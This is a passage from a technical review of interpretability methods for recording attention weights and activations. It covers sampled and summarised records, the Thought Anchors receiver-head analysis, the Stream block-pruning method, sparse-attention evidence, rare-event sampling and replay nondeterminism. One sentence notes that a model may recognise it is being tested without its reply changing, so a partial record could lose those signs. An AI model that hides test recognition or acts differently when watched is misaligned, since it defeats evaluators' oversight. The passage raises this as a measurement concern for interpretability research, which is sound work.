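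Some mistakes can get through without raising an error. Fake tensors reveal a position that doesn't exist, but not one that belongs to the wrong word. A loop over all generated tokens without a fixed end can also go wrong this way. According to NNsight's guide, the loop keeps waiting for another token after the model has finished, so the code below it never runs, and the user gets only a warning.

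Whether attention weights are available depends on how the operator loaded the model. Users of a shared copy can't switch it to unfused attention themselves, so if the server uses a fused kernel, NNsight has no attention weights to return.

Users can still recompute attention weights on the server. `.source` gives access to the inputs of the attention function, which in Llama-style models are the queries and keys after rotation. Users can calculate the weights for a few heads from these inputs and return only a summary. They can also change a weight, multiply the new weights by the values and replace the kernel's output with the result. This method suits only short texts, and users have to reproduce any score cap, window or sink that the model applies.

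## Recording samples and summaries instead of the whole

Researchers who use a shared remote model usually download only a summary of each run. Many who have their own hardware also keep only a sample or summary of the attention weights and activations, because a well-chosen part can answer their question or because the full record for a long text is too large to keep.

### The case for a partial record

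Many questions concern only a small part of a run. To find which passages a model used for its final answer, a researcher can start with the attention weights of the answer's tokens and ignore the other rows of each matrix.

People also have to condense a complete record before they can interpret it. For a text of 4,208 tokens, a model with 1,920 heads computes about 17 billion attention weights, excluding the zeros above the diagonal. A researcher will average these weights, rank them or plot a few. If the researcher already knows which summary to use, computing it during the run gives the same result without storing all the weights.

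In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. They consider the usual analysis of single forward passes too fine-grained for a model that keeps reading its own output. They study sentences instead, because a sentence often matches one step, while a paragraph may mix several. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) compare the trace's role in a reasoning model to that of activations in a single forward pass.

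When texts are very long, researchers have little choice but to record samples or summaries of the attention weights. Rosser and colleagues describe a million tokens as the standard limit for leading models. At that length, one head's attention matrix takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. A model with as many heads as Llama 3.1 70B would produce about 10 petabytes for a single text.

### What researchers leave out

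One option is to leave out tokens. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge invented criminal cases. They trained probes on activations from three layers to predict, at each sentence, whether the model was leaning towards "guilty" or "innocent". The best probes were right for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. When trained on only the last tenth of each trace's sentences, a probe on layer 16 still reached 85%. Part of the drop was probably due to fewer training examples.

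Other studies record only some layers. Goodfire recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues recorded value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these layers had the clearest induction heads. They trained one sparse autoencoder on each layer and a third on both together. At the same reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They take this as evidence that the model spreads some attention features over several layers, so a recording of one layer may contain only part of a feature.

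Researchers can also choose how much to record from each head. Some heads attend only to nearby tokens, while others switch between nearby and distant tokens depending on the query. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* finds that the keys of nearby tokens are enough to predict which heads need distant ones. A researcher could use this prediction to keep full-length attention rows for those heads and short windows for the rest.

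A study of how a model uses its own reasoning may need only the answer tokens' rows of the attention matrix. For a 200-token answer after a 10,000-token reasoning trace, those rows hold about 4% of the nonzero attention weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the attention from answer tokens to reasoning tokens in three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. They found that the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning tokens, and that certain heads in the middle layers closely tracked the reasoning, including passages of self-questioning.

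The FlashInspect kernel from Blum and colleagues drops small weights and stores each remaining one with its token, head and layer.

The last option is to divide each matrix into square blocks and keep one number per block, which loses the detail inside. Code that first averages each row over blocks of keys produces an intermediate table much larger than the finished map. For 131,072 tokens and blocks of 128, the table takes 256 MiB per head and the map takes 2 MiB. *FlashPrefill* (2026), which uses such a map to speed up prefill rather than to study models, has a kernel that avoids the table by approximating each block's score, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens have similar attention patterns. A researcher who needs exact averages can use two passes, as Seeger and colleagues did for column sums, but then has to compute every score.

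The table shows how much of the attention record for Llama 3.1 70B remains after each kind of reduction, for a 131,072-token text. Most rows assume two bytes per number, but each thresholded weight takes eight because it includes a location, and each block position takes four.

| What the researcher keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 160 TiB |
| One layer | 2 TiB |
| 16 heads | 512 GiB |
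| The mean of every 32-by-32 block | 160 GiB |
| The last 100 rows of every head | 125 GiB |
| Weights of at least 0.1 | at most 50 GiB |
| The mean of every 128-by-128 block | 10 GiB |
| For every 32 queries, the positions of the 16 strongest 32-key blocks | 1.25 GiB |

### Thought Anchors: from tokens to sentences

Bogdan and colleagues looked for the sentences that most influence the rest of a reasoning trace, which they call thought anchors. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten difficult maths problems, all generated by R1-Distill Qwen-14B, another distilled DeepSeek model. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They repeated much of the work with R1-Distill Llama-8B.

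They suspected that later sentences attend more to important ones, and that certain heads are responsible. To find these heads, they did the following for every head and trace:

1. Average the attention weights between every pair of sentences, which turns the token-by-token matrix into a much smaller sentence-by-sentence one.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, counting only those at least four sentences away.
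3. Measure how much a few sentences stand out from the rest, using the kurtosis of these scores.

Suppose an early sentence has three tokens and a later one has two. The later sentence's first token has attention weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on the three early tokens, and its second token has weights of 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The entry for this pair of sentences is the mean of the six weights, 0.15. In a trace of ten sentences, the score of sentence 2 is the mean of its entries for sentences 6 to 10.

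Kurtosis is a standard measure of how strongly extreme values dominate a distribution. For N scores $x_i$ with mean $\bar x$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Two heads might each score ten sentences with a mean of 0.02. The first gives five sentences 0.01 and the other five 0.03, so every score is 0.01 from the mean and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. The second gives nine sentences 0.01 and one sentence 0.11. The large score is 0.09 from the mean, and raising this distance to the fourth power makes it dominate the sum, so the kurtosis is 8.1.

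Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over all traces and call the heads with the highest values receiver heads. The sentences that stand out in these heads are candidates for thought anchors.

Kurtosis measures how uneven the scores are, regardless of their size. If all of the second head's scores were a hundred times smaller, its kurtosis would still be 8.1, even though the head would hardly attend to distant sentences. The highest possible kurtosis also rises with the number of scores, from 8.1 for ten sentences to about 142 for 144 sentences. Long traces can therefore have more influence than short ones on which heads rank highest.

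### How the weights could have been obtained

*Thought Anchors* does not name the attention code that produced its weights, but unfused attention could easily have produced them. For a trace of average length, the 40 matrices of one layer take 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and all 48 layers take 68 gigabytes. The sentence-by-sentence matrices for the whole model take only about 80 megabytes. If the code averages each layer's matrices by sentence before computing the next layer, it never has to store the full 68 gigabytes.

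Bogdan and colleagues say that examining attention weights takes little compute because it requires no extra forward pass. This is true only if the run that generated the trace also saved its attention weights. If a serving engine with fused attention generated the trace, someone has to run the finished text through the model again to get the weights.

Even with that extra pass, using attention takes far less compute than the main alternative. To measure a sentence's importance directly, Bogdan and colleagues had the model write a new sentence in its place and continue to an answer. They did this 100 times per sentence and kept the cases in which the new sentence had a different meaning. At a typical sentence, half the text is still to be written, so an average trace requires generating about 30 million tokens.

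### What receiver heads attend to, and how much they matter

Heads with a high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have one on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

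These heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. In one trace, the problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20, then converted the number to decimal and got the correct answer, 19. The receiver heads attended more to sentences that began a new calculation or stated a key conclusion, such as the one pointing out that the two answers disagreed.

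To test whether receiver heads matter for the answer, Bogdan and colleagues removed receiver heads and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

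Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. The gap at 512 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads. The result suggests that receiver heads matter more than others on average, but doesn't show that a small set of them controls the reasoning.

The link between attention and importance is also weak. Within each trace, Bogdan and colleagues compared a sentence's receiver-head score with its effect on later sentences in the replacement test. The rank correlation averaged 0.22, although it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. They argue that the score is still useful because it takes so little compute.

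A sentence's position also affects its score. Tokens late in a trace divide their attention among more preceding sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But late sentences are also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. They report that exploratory checks found no sign that position had invalidated their findings, and their only correction is to ignore pairs of sentences that are close together.

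Two results appeared in the 14B model but not in the Llama model. Receiver heads were more common in later layers, and the sentences they attended to most received 1.8 times as much attention as in the corresponding base model, which was not trained in reasoning. However, JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads mainly in layers 19 to 31 of the same Llama model when it judged legal cases. Their work was a five-day student project, but the difference suggests that the location of receiver heads may depend on the kind of text.

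They also suggest that averaging over all the tokens in a sentence may hide strong attention to a few important words. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), another group's paper on how to make a model's reasoning harder to copy, nevertheless uses the sentence-level score to find influential sentences in traces from R1-Distill Qwen-7B.

### Stream: searching for the strongest blocks

To calculate sentence averages, the software must compute every attention weight, even if it stores none of them. Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to avoid computing most of these weights. Stream is based on Hierarchically Pruned (HiP) attention, a method for speeding up models on long texts.

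Stream divides the tokens into blocks, typically of 32, which is about the length of a sentence. For each block of queries, it looks for the k blocks of keys with the highest scores. The score of a key block is the largest dot product between any of its keys and any query in the query block. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the key blocks into k ranges of equal length.
2. Split every range in half, which gives 2k ranges.
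3. In each range, compute the score of the first key block that the causal mask allows.
4. Keep the k ranges with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until each range is a single block.

Suppose there are eight key blocks and k is 2. If the software computed every score for one query block, it would get the following.

| Key block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
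| Score | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Stream starts with two groups, blocks 1–4 and 5–8, and splits each into two pairs. It scores only the first block of each pair, getting 9, 2, 3 and 6, and keeps pairs 1–2 and 7–8. In the second round it scores those four blocks individually and keeps blocks 1 and 7. Block 4 has the second-highest score, but Stream discards it without computing that score because block 3, the first in its pair, scored only 2. Stream therefore only estimates the top k blocks and can miss a high-scoring one.

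In exchange, the search needs far fewer scores on long texts. A text of 131,072 tokens has 4,096 blocks of 32, and halving takes at most 12 rounds. With k set to 16, each query block needs at most 384 block scores, compared with up to 4,096 for a full search. For a text of T tokens, the number of query blocks grows with T and the number of rounds with log T, so the total time is O(T log T). The output is a list of k positions per query block, which takes O(T) memory. Both limits hold if k stays the same as texts get longer. Keeping a fixed percentage of the blocks would make memory grow with the square of the length again.

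### Choosing k with two output tokens

Rosser and colleagues choose k, the number of blocks to keep, by running the model with attention restricted to the selected blocks and comparing its output with the original. They use a binary search to find the smallest k at which the model still produces two tokens in a row that match the original output. The search requires about log₂ k forward passes, each taking less than twice as long as a normal one.

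Rosser and colleagues leave the first three layers unpruned, a choice their own test supported. HiP's developers had found that attention in the first few layers is much less concentrated and that pruning it can severely damage the model's output.

### Results on reasoning traces and needle retrieval

The first experiment used Stream to look for thought anchors in traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B. Stream pruned 97 to 99% of the links between tokens while preserving the two output tokens. The blocks that received the most attention in the full matrices remained visible in the pruned ones.

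Rosser and colleagues report that the pruned record takes 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full matrices. Dropping 99% of the weights would reduce memory only by a factor of 100. Most of the additional reduction comes from storing one position for each block of 1,024 token pairs instead of the attention weights inside it. At 10,000 tokens, for example, the full matrix takes 200 megabytes. A list of three key blocks for each of 313 query blocks takes under 4 kilobytes at four bytes per position.

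The second experiment used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must retrieve one fact (the needle) from a long text. With Gemma 3 1B and texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, Stream pruned 90 to 96% of the links, and the path from the needle to the output remained visible.

At 1,000 tokens, Rosser and colleagues also compared a run that retrieved the needle (k = 6) with one that failed (k = 3). They subtracted the links in the failed run from those in the successful one to see which links made the difference. The needle's information seemed to reach the output by two routes, one through two blocks shortly after the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

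A list of top blocks suits a head that concentrates its attention on a few places. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 300 blocks, a list of the top three covers only 1% of it, while block means include all of it. But a single weight of 0.9 in an otherwise empty 32-by-32 block gives a mean below 0.001, which is easy to overlook on a map.

### Where Stream falls short

In texts longer than 8,000 tokens, retrieval often failed when the needle was near the end. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed k. With k set to 6, a query block that can attend to 12 key blocks keeps half of them, but one that can attend to 300 keeps 2%, so pruning is heaviest towards the end of a text. They propose letting k vary with position. It is unclear how much pruning it took to cause the failures, because *Stream* describes a larger value of its sparsity setting as more pruning, but in its formula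 a larger value gives a larger k and therefore less pruning.

The kinds of text that attracted attention changed with trace length, as the receiver heads did. In short traces, blocks with calculations stood out, whereas Bogdan and colleagues had found that such sentences received little attention. In longer traces, planning, doubt and checking stood out too. At all lengths, the problem statement and the final answer received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the strong attention first tokens often receive and to the closeness of tokens near the end.

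They also needed ordinary attention matrices to choose the heads for these comparisons, since they picked heads by the kurtosis of their block means. The experiments therefore show that Stream's output resembles the full matrices when both are available, but not that it can find receiver heads in a text too long for full matrices, where researchers would need it most.

Two matching tokens are a weak test, because a model can start its answer correctly and go wrong later, or produce the same words through a different computation. Rosser and colleagues reply that once two tokens matched in their tests, the model typically reproduced the whole output, and that a more gradual measure would have no obvious threshold. They accept that the test may not capture the complete causal path.

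Stream also leaves out the MLPs and the rest of the residual stream, so its maps show where attention could have carried information but not what the model did with it. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the method and propose adding the missing parts in future work. Their code is not yet optimised for particular hardware and runs more slowly than they would like. They say the real validation would be a new discovery made with Stream.

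## Do partial records miss what matters?

Researchers who keep only samples or summaries assume that the data they discard matters little. They point out that most heads put most of their attention on a few tokens, and that the same heads and features recur across many texts, so a modest sample should include them. Researchers who record everything reply that a partial record leaves out what they are looking for, such as a feature that appears once in a million tokens or information that a head gathers by putting tiny weights on thousands of tokens.

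### How concentrated attention is

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measured how concentrated attention is in Llama 3 8B by counting how many keys it took to reach 75% of the last token's attention. The test used 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, each a string of Wikipedia extracts. In layer 16, most heads needed only a small number of the 4,000 keys. Attention was least concentrated in the first layer, and *ProxyAttn* (2025) also describes the first layer of a Llama model as very dense.

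Li (2026), in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval*, counted the keys needed to approximate each head's output to within a fixed error. The number varied about a hundredfold across layers, heads and generation steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and texts of 128K tokens, the median in the first layer was 2.9% of the keys, about ten times the median in the other layers. A record with the same number of entries for every head therefore wastes space on some heads and omits needed keys for others.

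A layer can spread its attention widely without being important. The Maryland and Salesforce researchers limited each layer to its strongest keys and found that the model did better with fewer keys in the early layers and more in the late ones, even though the first layer spreads its attention most widely.

Yang and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Sparse Weights* that a few large weights can also make attention look more concentrated than it is. If one token gets a weight of 0.1 and 900 others get 0.001 each, a plot of the row shows one bright spot, but the other 900 tokens hold 90% of the attention. Leaving them out removes the weighted sum of their value vectors from the head's output. That sum is close to zero if the vectors cancel and large if they point the same way, and the attention weights alone don't show which is the case.

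There is good evidence that the same heads do similar work in different texts. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on how well they retrieve distant tokens. Only a small minority scored highly, almost all in the later half of the model, and the scores hardly changed between documents. This supports recording a fixed set of heads, though Rosser and colleagues' results for receiver heads are a reason to choose the set using texts of similar length.

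### Removing most of the attention

Sparse attention methods test this more directly. They speed up a model by skipping most query-key pairs, and if the model still answers correctly, it did not need the skipped pairs for that answer. Sparsity is the share of pairs skipped, so a sparsity of 0.95 leaves one pair in 20.

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on nine tasks without retraining the models. The models were from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the texts were 16K to 128K tokens long. The results depended heavily on the task.

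| Task | Example | Effect of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | Answer a reading-comprehension question | Little loss even at 0.95 |
| Several separate facts | Answer 16 questions about chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Information spread over the text, or several steps | Find the ten most frequent words, or follow a chain of variables | Loss at 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |

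An average over all nine tasks would hide the last row.

Sparsity reduced performance less on longer texts. With one pair in 20 kept, the models lost about 33% of their normal performance at 16K tokens, 26% at 32K and 20% at 64K. But a twentieth of a 64K text is four times as many tokens as a twentieth of a 16K text. Nawrot and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens kept has to grow with the length of the text, but more slowly. This fits the retrieval failures that Rosser and colleagues attributed to Stream's fixed k. The study did not cover summarisation or reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the long reasoning traces that Bogdan and colleagues examined.

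Some of these losses occurred because the methods have to estimate which pairs matter before computing them. A recording tool that has computed all the weights can pick the largest ones exactly. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tested exact selection with Qwen 3.8 27B, letting each token attend only to the start of the text, a window of recent tokens and the keys with the highest exact scores. At 128K tokens, the model kept 98% of its accuracy on RULER, a set of long-text tests, while each token attended to 0.8% of the keys. Finding a single fact took 16 keys besides the start and the window. Accuracy fell first on word counting and the harder tests with many similar keys.

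The Maryland and Salesforce researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B. To reach 95% of normal performance, the model needed 0.001% of the keys when finding one fact and 8.87% when counting words. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is about one key and about 11,600 keys, respectively. Their method limits attention only during decode, after a prefill with full attention. The stored keys and values could therefore already contain information gathered from many tokens during prefill, and the test provides little evidence about the prompt's own rows of the attention matrix.

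### Why the same answer can have a different explanation

These tests show that part of the attention is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model normally produces it that way. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) finds that a model keeps working after heavy compression as long as at least one usable route from the evidence to the answer survives.

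Suppose two attention heads both copy a name from the start of a text to the end, and either one is enough for the right answer. A pruned record that keeps only one of them passes the test. A researcher who reads that record would wrongly expect the model to fail without the recorded head, because the real model would still answer correctly using the other.

The share of attention that a record covers in each layer can also mislead. *SAS* (2026) compared two ways of training a program to select blocks of tokens. One imitated each layer's full attention, and the other, SAS, optimised the model's final output. SAS covered less attention in almost every layer, but its selections across all layers combined included more of the blocks that the full model attended to. A record of those selections could show that at least one layer used a passage without showing every layer that did.

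A partial record can miss things that don't affect the model's answer. For example, a model may give the same reply whether or not it recognises that someone is testing it, so a record that preserves the reply may still lose the signs of recognition.

### Retraining a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took a different approach and changed the model so that it needed fewer links between tokens. They added a gate to every query-key pair. The gate is open (1) or closed (0), and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key:

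$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model multiplies each attention weight by its gate, so a closed gate removes the link. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction error close to a target. It pushes harder to close gates when the error is below the target and less hard when the error is above it.

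OLMo 7B ended up using 0.44% of its links, or roughly one or two per token in each head. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, used 0.22%. Prediction loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287 for OLMo and from 3.48 to 3.501 for GPT-2. These rises correspond to increases of about 5% and 2% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

The retrained models were much easier to analyse. In one test, GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence. Explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the retrained one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

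The results show that a model can perform about equally well with very few links, at least on the texts of 64 and 512 tokens used in training, but this doesn't mean the original model uses only those links. The original seems to use more, since it spread a simple copying task over 61 heads, and a record of nine of them would have missed most of the mechanism. A researcher could treat the retrained model's nine heads as a hypothesis about the original model, then test it by changing the corresponding heads in the original.

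### How many rare events a sample contains

If an event occurs at a fraction f of all tokens, the chance that a random sample of m tokens contains none is

$$(1-f)^m\approx e^{-fm}$$

and the expected number of cases is fm.

| Sampled tokens | Cases at one in a million | Chance of none | Cases at one in a billion | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 0.01 | 99% |
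| 3 billion | 3,000 | practically 0 | 3 | 5% |

A sample of ten million tokens is almost certain to include an event that occurs once per million tokens. But it would contain only about ten cases, which may be too few to tell what they have in common, and the estimated frequency would typically be off by about a third. With 3,000 cases, the typical error is about 2%.

The formula assumes that events are independent, which is often wrong for text. If the event comes in bursts of 100 tokens, each within a single document, the same overall frequency means one burst per 100 million tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens in whole documents then has a 90% chance of missing the event. Keeping one random token in 100 from a billion tokens takes no more storage and reduces that chance to about 0.2%, but the model has to process a hundred times as much text.

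A partial record can be better than a complete one for finding rare events that are visible in the recorded layer, because it covers more text in the same space. Goodfire's 33 terabytes held one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. The same space would hold all the attention matrices and residual streams of Llama 3.1 70B for only about 2.8 million tokens, in texts of 1,024 tokens. An event that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 3,000 times in the first record and about 3 times in the second. After finding the event in a partial record, the researcher can rerun the texts that contain it and record everything. A complete record is better when nobody knows where in the model to look.

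### Samples that are not random

A larger sample doesn't help if the recording tool is more likely to drop the cases of interest. DMI-Lib, for example, can drop the newest requests when its buffer fills up. Suppose a service receives 500,000 requests in quiet hours, including 100 attempts at misuse, and 500,000 in busy hours, including 900 attempts, for a true rate of 0.1%. If the tool keeps every quiet-hour request but only one in ten from busy hours, the record has 190 attempts among 550,000 requests, a rate of about 0.035%. Recording for ten times as long would make this estimate look more precise, but it would still be about 0.035%.

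Researchers can correct this if they know each request's chance of being in the record. Counting every busy-hour request ten times gives 100 + 900 = 1,000 attempts among a million requests, which is the true rate. This method, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, fails when some cases have no chance of inclusion. If only the largest attention weights are kept, no correction can recover the small ones.

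Li applies the same idea to attention. For a threshold τ, the method keeps every weight above τ. It keeps each smaller weight w with probability w/τ and counts those it keeps as τ. Suppose a row has one weight of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.001, and τ is 0.05. The large weight always stays. Each small weight has a 2% chance of staying, so about ten remain, and together they count as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same total as the original 500. Keeping the 11 largest weights instead would preserve only 0.51 of the row's total of 1.

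This made a large difference when models had to find the most common words in a 32K-token text. Both reduced versions in the table read the same number of keys.

| Model | Full attention | Largest weights only | Weighted random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 34.4 | 74.4 |

Li developed the method to speed up decoding, but it would also suit recording. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 600 keys per head and step at 128K tokens. If every row needed that many, at eight bytes per entry, the record for one text would take about 0.6 TiB instead of 32 TiB. The record would show roughly how much attention goes to each part of the text, including attention spread thinly over many tokens. It would still omit most of the small individual weights, so a researcher looking for one particular weak link would probably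 not find it.

### Whether attention weights explain outputs at all

Missing some attention weights matters less if the weights are a poor guide to what the model does. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different attention weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

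Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must cover the whole model. Even when they could find alternative attention weights, those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. They worked with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, so the exchange does not settle the question for transformers with thousands of heads.

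Two papers differ in emphasis when describing another paper from that year, by Serrano and Smith. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites it for a weak correlation between attention and importance, and argues that researchers should remove components and observe the effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that Serrano and Smith found that attention weights predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

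In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% in the models they checked, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 3B showed signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT 1.3B. They conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour but does not control it. However, they changed every head in every layer by the same amount, which could hide a strong effect in a few heads.

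Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why the choice of heads matters. They wanted to predict which parts of a text influence an answer. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked poorly for some models, so they gave each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head h in layer ℓ to source s (a word or sentence), averaged over the answer's tokens. Learning the coefficients θ required blocking random halves of the sources and measuring how the probability of the answer changed. This took about 64,000 forward passes, but only has to be done once per model.

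On new texts, the scores predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra forward passes per text. This held for Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Attention weights can therefore predict causal effects if the researcher knows which heads are predictive. The method also needs only a partial record, which for a model with 5,120 heads, such as Llama 3.1 70B, would be 5,120 numbers per source. Averaging those into one number would save more space but lose the differences between heads that the predictions depend on.

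### An experiment that could settle the question

Rosser and colleagues compared pruned attention matrices with full ones, but they did not test which gave better causal predictions. An experiment that does so could work as follows:

1. Run a model on texts short enough to record completely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attention matrices of one 8,192-token text take 128 GiB, so 100 texts need 12.5 TiB.
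2. Make several partial records of equal size from the complete one, such as the largest weights, block means and a weighted random sample. Because all of them come from the same runs, differences between software versions can't affect the comparison.
3. Apply the same analysis to every record, and have it score each sentence by its influence on the answer.
4. Remove sentences from the original model's input and check the scores against what happens.

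Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures that would suit the last step. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer Y when the k highest-scoring sources are missing from the input X:

$$\text{drop}_k=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k)$$

If removing five sentences lowers the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, its natural log-probability drops by 2.3. By comparison, a partial record whose top five sentences give a drop of 2.2 has missed little, while one whose top five give a drop of 0.5 would have missed most of what mattered. The linear datamodeling score also covers the remaining sentences. It is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities of the answer across many random removals of sentences.

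Removing random sets of sentences also helps detect redundant routes to the answer. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, removing only one changes nothing, but removing a random half of the sentences will take out both about a quarter of the time. To test claims about heads instead of sentences, the researcher would have to patch or remove heads in the same way.

The tasks should include word counting and multi-step questions, where sparse attention did worst, and some of the texts should contain a known rare feature. The experiment should also repeat the comparison at several text lengths. If partial records fell further behind complete ones each time the length doubled, researchers would have reason to distrust them for very long texts, where there is no complete record for comparison.

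## Does the recorded run match the deployed model?

Even a complete record can mislead if it comes from a different run than the one under study. Researchers often generate text in a fast serving engine, then run the finished text through the model again (a replay) to record its internals. Goodfire's recordings of Kimi K2 Thinking and the caches from TransformerBridge's `generate` function both come from replays. A replay with the same parameters follows the same formulas, so it would produce the same attention weights and activations in exact arithmetic, but on a GPU the values usually differ.

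Rounding differences between a replay and the original run sometimes change which word the model generates, and that word may be the reason for the study. This is the argument for capturing activations inside the inference engine during the original run. People who rely on replays can argue that these differences are far smaller than anything they want to explain.

### Why the same formulas give different numbers

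Bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

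Matrix kernels usually keep their running sums in 32 bits and round to 16 bits only when they write the result, so their errors are smaller than in this example. But when a sum falls close to the midpoint between two 16-bit numbers, a tiny change can still make it round to the other one, which changes the input to every later layer.

A text's activations depend on how many other requests the engine was handling at the time, which a replay rarely reproduces. The number of requests affects the batch size, which changes the order in which GPU cores add numbers. When there are many rows to process, each core can sum a whole row by itself, but when there are few, the kernel may keep more cores busy by splitting each row's sum between them and combining the parts afterwards. A popular explanation is that cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish, but Thinking Machines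 Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is mostly wrong for a model's forward pass. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results every time.

Replaying a generated answer as a prompt can change the order in which attention adds its terms, even if the batch size stays the same. Suppose an attention kernel reads keys in blocks of 32. It reads a 128-token text processed at once in four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the key-value cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it reads the first 80 in three blocks and the other 48 in two, so the same 128 terms are grouped differently.

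*LLM-42* (2026) lists normalisation and communication between GPUs as further places where the order can change. With tensor parallelism, running the model on four GPUs instead of one also regroups the terms.

An engine that quantises the parameters, storing them in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, runs a slightly different model. A 16-bit replay will not match it, whatever the summation order.

### Recording can change the run too

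Capturing activations inside the engine avoids the replay but can introduce a small difference of its own. To test this, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3 0.6B in vLLM with their capture library, DMI-Lib, and compared the model's output with and without each capture point.

| Captured quantity | Output in bfloat16 | Output in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream and normalisation outputs | Identical | Identical |
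| Queries and keys | Different | Identical |
| Values, head results and attention output | Identical | Identical |
| MLP inputs, neurons and outputs | Identical | Identical |
| Final scores for the next token | Identical | Identical |
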